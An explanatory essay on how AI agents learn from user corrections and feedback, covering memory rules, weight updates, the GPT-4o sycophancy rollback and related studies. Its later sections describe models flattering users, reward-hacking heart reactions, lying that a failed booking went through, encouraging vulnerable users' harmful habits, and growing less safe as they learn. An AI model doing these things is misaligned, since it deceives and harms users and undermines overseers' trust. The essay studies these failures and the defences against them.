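A comment like "you used last year's refund policy" can improve later runs without any training if someone writes it down and the agent reads it when a similar case comes up. This works for the many organisations that can't retrain their model or that rely on prompting instead, like most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed.

### From one correction to a rule

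Suppose the shop has a second agent that answers staff questions from the sales database. In 2026 an accountant asks how much the shop refunded last year, and the agent adds up January to December 2025. The accountant replies, "Use the fiscal year, not the calendar year." The correction then goes through four steps:

1. The software saves the question, the agent's database query and the accountant's reply.
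2. A language model turns them into a rule: "WHEN finance staff ask for a yearly total, THEN use the fiscal year, 1 April to 31 March."
3. A week later another accountant asks what the shop spent on deliveries last year. The software searches the stored rules for those closest in meaning to the question and finds this one.
4. The software adds the rule to the text the model reads, and the model writes a query for April 2025 to March 2026.

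The second step is the hardest. "Refund totals start in April" is too narrow to help with deliveries, while "always use the fiscal year" is so broad that it would spoil the marketing team's comparison of two Christmases. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) prompts a model to store a rule only if it meets three conditions. The agent must have made an identifiable decision, some result or feedback must link that decision to progress or to preventing an error, and the rule must still be useful without the names and values of the original case. The accountant's correction meets all three conditions, unlike an unexplained thumbs down.

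Some systems keep the original case as well as the rule. Databricks' *MemAlign*, a method for correcting language models that act as judges, shows the judge every general rule, plus the few past examples most similar to the new case. Removing either the rules or the examples made the judge worse.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much an agent with fixed weights can learn this way. They used Spark, a memory system from their employer, The Memory Company. The agent served simulated bank customers in 97 tasks from τ-bench, and a program checked whether the bank's database ended up in the right state. In every condition the agent could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each task four times, and the memory started empty.

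One version of the agent was told only whether each attempt was right or wrong. Another also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Both versions wrote a rule after each attempt. After a success, the rule named the situation and the action that had worked. After a failure with no correction, the agent could only write a warning against what it had done. With a correction, it recorded the right action, and the software rejected the rule if it left out an important value, such as a product name. On later attempts, the agent itself had to search the memory.

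The table shows how many of the 97 tasks each version solved.

| Model and feedback | First attempt | Fourth attempt | At least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, verdict and correction | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verdict and correction | 26 | 48 | 62 |

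Over all four attempts, Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 10.3% with verdicts and to 17.0% with corrections. Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. The difference between verdicts and corrections was largest on the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory. It solved 22 of them with corrections but only five with verdicts, because a warning rules out one wrong action and the agent still has to find the right one. This comparison is the closest thing to an ablation in the study, since Tablan and colleagues didn't test what the rule format or the check on exact values contributed.

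Corrections didn't make Mistral dependable, though. After solving a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 65% of the time, barely above the 61% without memory. With verdicts, the rate was 88%, perhaps because the rules written from verdicts mostly recorded things the agent could already do. On the fourth attempt, after up to three chances to write down the right answer, Mistral still failed 74 tasks and Sonnet 49. Missing knowledge was clearly not the only obstacle. Even with the necessary documents in the prompt, the best models in the benchmark's published results solve only about 40% of the tasks.

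The study also gives little evidence that the memory helps with new kinds of task. When the agent first tried the later tasks, it already had lessons from the earlier ones in memory, but it did about as well as it did without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because the tasks have little in common. They argue that the memory isn't just a list of answers, since the simulated customer behaves differently each time and a different model can use the rules. Mistral succeeded 28.9% of the time when it read Sonnet's finished memory, and Sonnet improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. Both tests used the same 97 tasks, so they are better evidence that a company can keep its corrections when it switches models than that the corrections help with unfamiliar cases.

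### How far a few comments can go

Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* reports better results on new questions in a test with Knowledge Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions from an organisation's documents. In one example, the assistant suggests the function weekofyear(), which works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, the one the expert's users prefer. The expert points this out. When a user later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the assistant adds PostgreSQL to its document search and gives an answer that works there. Databricks has added the method to Agent Bricks, its product for building agents (InfoQ, 2025).

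To use a stored comment, the system has to determine which later questions the comment applies to and which parts of the system should change. If the comment affected only the final answer, the assistant might still retrieve the wrong documentation.

Four comments clearly improved the answers to unseen questions. With 32, the score for meeting the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and the score for complete answers rose by 12 percentage points. Databricks wrote the comments from a fixed list of expectations, and a language model judged the answers against the same list, so the result shows that a few consistent preferences can improve many answers. Real experts contradict each other and forget to mention things, so they would probably need more than 32 comments. The assistant also only answers questions, which is easier than carrying out a long task.

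An agent can also build its memory from ordinary use. In Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents*, an agent that turns business questions into database queries learned from users' past conversations, which a language model had filtered for helpfulness. After 62 records, its score rose from 2.5% to over 50%, while an agent with expert-written instructions scored 33%.

### Training the lessons into the weights

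However many corrections the software stores, the model that reads them stays the same. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls such an agent a "frozen novice" and argues for training what it has learned into its weights. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, combine the two approaches. Their method first has a model read records of its own runs, one after another, and write a growing list of general lessons. Training then minimises

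the average over tokens of KL(model without the lessons ‖ frozen copy with the lessons).

This moves the model's output closer to what it would have written with the list in its context, much as Cursor trains Composer to act as if it had seen a hint. The improved model then produces new runs, and the cycle repeats. The developer needs records of the runs but doesn't need a reward or access to the user's systems.

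The Microsoft Research team tested this on two small text games whose rules the models had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The table shows the share of games won after one round.

| Game and model | Material | In the prompt | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | None | 7.5% | – |
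| | Raw records of runs | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| | Lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | None | 7.3% | – |
| | Lessons from a larger model | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| | Lessons from its own runs | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Raw records barely helped, so most of the value came from generalising them. Training also worked better than leaving the lessons in the prompt, where the gains levelled off as the list grew. Results improved with further rounds, and by the third round on Frozen Lake the model's responses were about 30% shorter. The model's ability to follow unrelated instructions stayed close to its original level, but declined when the team trained it on text written by the copy with the lessons instead of on its own text.

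The small model learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, but Mistral did better with Sonnet's memory than with its own. These results may be compatible, because Sonnet's memory covered almost twice as many solved tasks and contained exact actions, while the games required strategies that a small model may not be able to carry out.

The lessons in these experiments came from messages about, for example, whether a move had hit a wall, not from people. The method could use the accountant's correction in the same way, but Dong and colleagues didn't test it on human corrections or on anything as complicated as a company's database.

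### Memory compared with weight updates

| | Memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds or minutes | About five hours in Cursor's loop, weeks at Airbnb |
| Undoing a correction | Delete or edit the entry | Restore an older version and lose later improvements, or train again |
| Tracing a decision | Staff can read the rules and log which ones the agent retrieved | Nobody can read off what a single correction changed |
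| Reach | One user, a team or everyone, as soon as the rule is stored | Everyone who uses the new version |
| Cost | Cheap to add, but each use needs a search and extra text | Expensive to train and test, but no extra text afterwards |
| Changing the base model | The rules carry over | The developer has to train again |

MemAlign takes seconds to learn from fewer than 50 examples and about a minute and a half for up to 1,000, and each round costs between one and 12 cents. But each later judgement takes up to a second longer. These figures are for judges, which make one decision at a time, whereas an agent that searches its memory before each of 50 steps would face the delay 50 times.

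Deleting a correction may not delete the general rule drawn from it. MemAlign addresses this by updating its rules when a user removes a record. Developers lose this option once they train the rule into the model's weights, as in Online Experiential Learning.

Memory is better for a fact that may change, such as the start of the fiscal year. Training is better for habits that apply to almost every run, because they would otherwise take up space in every prompt.

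### How stored corrections go wrong

A stored correction can help with one decision and cause an error in another. *ScopeMem* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the nearest pharmacy and text its address to someone. A record of an earlier run led it to choose the second pharmacy on the list, which was correct, but also to choose the first sharing option, which had been Messages in the earlier run and was now WhatsApp. Without the record, the agent would have chosen the wrong pharmacy but the right sharing option. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives the example of a search for people "at least 18", which should include 18-year-olds. Applying a correction for that search to one for people "strictly above 18" would wrongly include them. The paper's method stores each correction together with the condition under which it applies.

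Rules also go out of date. If the shop moves the start of its fiscal year to January, the old rule will keep producing wrong totals until someone replaces it. Databricks warns that an agent may keep querying tables after a company has renamed or deleted them. Simply adding new rules doesn't solve this. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a memory that a model could edit with one that only grew. In one test, the agent's code scored 69.3 with the edited memory, which had 40 entries, and 62.7 with the growing memory, which reached 462. The agent could read only five entries at a time, and near-duplicates may have crowded out useful ones. *Live-Evo* (2026) runs tasks with and without memory and lowers the weight of entries that didn't help. This reduces the influence of outdated rules, but only after they have made some results worse.

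The agent may also fail to find the right rule. When it runs its own searches, as in *Learning on the Job*, it has to choose search terms without having seen what the memory contains. If a user asks "How did we do in 2025?" without mentioning a fiscal year, the agent may not search for a rule about fiscal years.

The agent may not follow a rule even when it reads it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 29 preferences drawn from corrections that one programmer had given coding agents over about two months. The models met 32% of the preferences with no rules, 42.5% with Mem0, a widely used memory system, and 55% with every rule in the prompt. Showing only the relevant rules gave 54%, so a small team may not need a search system. The best result, 70%, came from adding explicit criteria and checking the agent's work against them. The TellOnce system builds such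 checks automatically and can block an action or ask for a revision. The shop could have a program check the dates in each finance query before it runs, which is more reliable than depending on the model to follow the rule.

The widest damage comes from shared memory, where an agent can apply one person's convention to everyone. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the accountant's. One user of a hospital database says that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition, applies it when a colleague later asks for last year's patients, and gives a wrong count. The team planted 34 harmless conventions like this in shared memories, then gave the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, related tasks that it could solve without them. The conventions changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. Because the team chose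 conventions that would conflict with the later tasks, the rate in ordinary use is surely lower. But on one hospital dataset, 98% of the failures were wrong answers with no error message, which a user would have little chance of noticing.

When a language model removed personal conventions before storage, the rate fell from 57% to 6% in a simulated Slack workspace, where the memory contained only conversation. On the two hospital datasets, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The memory there also contained database code, and the convention remained in the code after the model removed it from the text.

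Labeling each preference with its user doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues found agents applying other users' preferences despite clear labels and instructions not to. Their system, ShareMem, shares methods between users but looks up preferences only in the current user's records. On a web-browsing benchmark, sharing methods raised the proportion of correct steps by two to four percentage points for users with no experience of a site, but the gain disappeared for users who already had plenty of experience.

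Shared methods also have to be correct. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, the share of correct steps fell by 5.9 points with shared memory and 1.5 points without it. Databricks has seen agents cite their own faulty notebooks from earlier runs and reuse the results with more confidence. An agent might repeat a mistake by chance even without memory, but storing the mistake also lets the agent retrieve it later as evidence.

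## How learning from users' reactions goes wrong

Most faults in an agent's memory start with a correction that was right in one situation but wrong in another. Training on users' reactions can go wrong even when every reaction is sincere, because people sometimes like answers that harm them or others. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT, a chat assistant rather than an agent, but developers now train agents on users' reactions too.

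### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

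Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the reward puts an honest answer 0.2 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer by 0.08. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.12 ahead, and any two leave it 0.04 ahead. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Testing each change alone wouldn't reveal the problem. OpenAI hasn't published the real reward weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

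The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results and user trial were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

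The trial with users was a weak check because it partly measured the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had just trained on. The automated tests didn't have that flaw, but they covered other things, so the testers' impressions were the only relevant warning.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the measurements look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

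### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the heart reactions that people leave in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart, using a million messages, a tenth of which had one. They added this reward to existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and compared three versions in a live trial with at least a million prompts each.

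| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when a conversation ends on a friendly note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, and once did so right after the user had said hello. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the version with the highest weight, but the middle version already used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original.

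The largest reported fall in helpfulness is 16%, but only the difference between reward scores matters. That difference is 0.25, and σ(0.25) is about 0.56, so the helpfulness model predicts that people would choose the original version's answer 56 times in 100. The loss per answer is small, but Meta would accept it across all its traffic to gain 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to refusals. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may like an answer that isn't good.

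### Manipulating only the users who respond to it

A model can also learn to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on feedback from another language model, which played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

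The conversations covered therapy-like support, advice on risky choices, politics, and travel or restaurant bookings. In all of them, a harmful or dishonest reply could earn a high rating, and the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds. The booking assistant, the closest of these to a working agent, had a booking tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool calls and tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

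Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations vulnerable. These users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit, such as gambling, and the other 98% didn't. The model could read a short profile of each user, and it learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

The profiles described the vulnerable users as gullible, which made them easy to identify, but the model could also identify them from less obvious clues. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, it learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

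Average ratings can rise even as this kind of harm increases. Suppose 98% of users rate the model 8, and the other 2% rate honest advice 3 and encouragement 9. If the model learns to give that 2% encouragement instead of honest advice, its average rating rises from 7.90 to 8.02. Standard benchmarks also miss the change, because their prompts don't contain the clues that trigger it. In an experiment with 2% vulnerable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

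The training method also gave the minority disproportionate influence. The model was trained to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%, so if the vulnerable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the examples. Any system that learns mainly from strong reactions has a similar weakness.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about the booking but instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

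These experiments show what such training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, and real booking tools usually work. But Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could also train models to mislead real raters. Those models had no information about the individual raters, while a deployed agent often has a user's whole history.

### Who gives feedback and who doesn't

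Few people rate anything, and those who do are often delighted or annoyed. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34%, while their own corrected estimate was 83%. If q is the true share of good answers, and satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings with probabilities a and b, the share of positive ratings is

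q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b).

If 83% of answers are good (q = 0.83) and dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, 34% of ratings will be positive. The result is the same if 34% of answers are good and all users are equally likely to rate, so a developer can't distinguish the two cases from ratings alone.

Morandi and Viswanathan's method groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. It also needs a rough estimate of how often people click thumbs up and how much more often they click thumbs down. In a test that used simulated ratings and treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, the method was off by 4 to 13 percentage points with that estimate, and versions without it were off by 22 to 33. A plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 points.

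This kind of correction can fix an average, but a developer can't use it to learn what users who didn't react wanted. Meta's hearts clustered in conversations about personal bonds, recommendations and personal writing, so somebody who only asks about tax has little influence on the model. People who volunteer to rate models aren't typical users either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that conversations on a model-rating site were shorter and contained more odd and poorly defined requests than those on a free chatbot that people use for daily tasks.

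Some of the people an agent affects never get to rate it. If the blender shop also hosts small sellers, and its agent accepts a false claim against one of them, the customer is pleased, but the seller loses money and has no say in the rating. People who receive an agent's emails, or whose private details it passes on, don't rate it either. Some of Williams and colleagues' simulated users wanted support for theft or violence, and their victims didn't rate the agent. A reward that comes only from users doesn't count harm to other people unless a user happens to object.

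Malicious users can also corrupt feedback. Han and colleagues kept hostile examples in their training data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can lose some of its caution even when nobody acts maliciously. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up a memory from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones, without changing the model's weights. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out on BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents.

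| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The last column rules out longer prompts as the main cause. BrowserART has only 100 tasks, so a difference like Claude's could be due to chance. But with another memory system, the rate rose for all seven models on all three of the team's tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the memories describing how to get things done but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, and none recovered over time.

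Part of the increase came from agents learning the right format for their commands from the memory, not from lost caution. They completed harmful tasks that they would previously have attempted but failed to complete. These cases made up 5% to 17% of the newly unsafe results on BrowserART for most models, and 39% of Claude's in a test with household tasks.

Adding memories of refusals kept the agents safer but made them complete fewer harmless tasks. If a shop stores only its agent's successful refunds, the agent might have the opposite problem and gradually approve more doubtful claims.

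Training on an agent's own output can have a similar effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. One computer-using agent that had avoided phishing sites clicked on them after this training.

The closest test of learning from feedback is *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026). A personal assistant does ordinary tasks with a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. After feedback on whether it completed each task, it can rewrite its own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The team then freezes the assistant and compares it on new tasks with a copy that never learned. In one case, an assistant had rewritten a tool to hide sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

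The assistants that had learned completed 47.2% of the new tasks, against 35.7% for the copies, but they failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the copies failed none. The safety gap is inflated because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the copy would pass and the learning assistant would fail. Across all the task versions tried in the search, the learning assistants failed 32% and the copies failed 24%. Those figures still come from a search for differences, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

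Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worse when the fault was in a tool the agent had rewritten, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool leaks data.

### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Safety test results apply only to the version tested. If an outside evaluator needs two weeks and the developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done, about 67 newer versions will be out by the time the evaluator reports. Cursor runs its own tests before each release, but the five-hour cycle limits what they can cover.

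Comparing each version with the one before can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a model fails 2% of 1,000 safety tests, and each update adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate. Chance alone moves the difference between two versions by about 0.6 points, which hides the effect of any single update. After 67 updates, the failure rate is about 5.4%, and a comparison with the original version would show the change clearly, so developers should keep an old version as a fixed reference. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents with long-term memory, which can drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions without an anomaly at any single step.

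Memory makes testing harder still, because an agent keeps a separate memory for each customer, even when customers share a model. A developer that tests the agent with an empty memory is testing a version that hardly anyone uses after the first week. Testing every memory is impractical, but software could rerun a short set of safety tests whenever an agent rewrites its instructions or tools, and hold the change back if the agent fails. That would slow learning, but the delay seems reasonable for an agent that handles payments.

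### Which defences help

Extra reward signals help if they catch different mistakes and can't be outweighed by users' approval. When a developer adds rewards together, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, though they haven't tried it. The shop could likewise give no reward for a refund that breaks its policy, however happy the customer is.

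This works best where a program can check the rule. A language model is a less reliable second signal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they used feedback from users, yet AI judges frequently preferred the answers written without it. Such a judge could block real improvements as well as flattery. For deception, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a monitor that reads the full trajectory and keeps training alongside the agent.

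Developers also need measures they never train on. The shop could train on customers' ratings and keep the number of reopened complaints as a check. A developer can look for targeted manipulation by sending the same request with different user profiles and comparing the replies. But the trigger can be something nobody would think to vary, as the experiment with favourite colours shows. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, which outside evaluators usually can't do.

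Checking outcomes later protects against answers that please users only at first. A traveller may give a false booking confirmation a good rating, then discover at the airport that there is no booking. But if the model is updated every five hours, a result that takes 30 days arrives 144 versions later, so it is more useful for auditing the training than for steering each update. Delayed outcomes also miss some harm. If the agent talks a traveller out of the trip, the traveller may never learn that the booking tool failed. Return visits are a doubtful measure of benefit. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, but people may also return because it flatters them.

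Expert reviewers can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, as long as they see the tool calls as well as the messages. They are less useful for finding rare harm. If a model manipulates 2% of users, reviewers have to read about 150 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and many more if the harm is rarer. Reviewers also need to be able to stop a release when they have doubts, which they couldn't do at OpenAI in April 2025.

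Developers can limit the damage from a new version by releasing it to a few users first, if they measure the right things during the trial. OpenAI ran such a trial before the full release, and the results raised no alarm. Its rollback worked well. But restoring a model's old weights doesn't restore an agent's old memory, so developers need to save copies of both. Rollback also can't undo a decision that a user made on the agent's advice.
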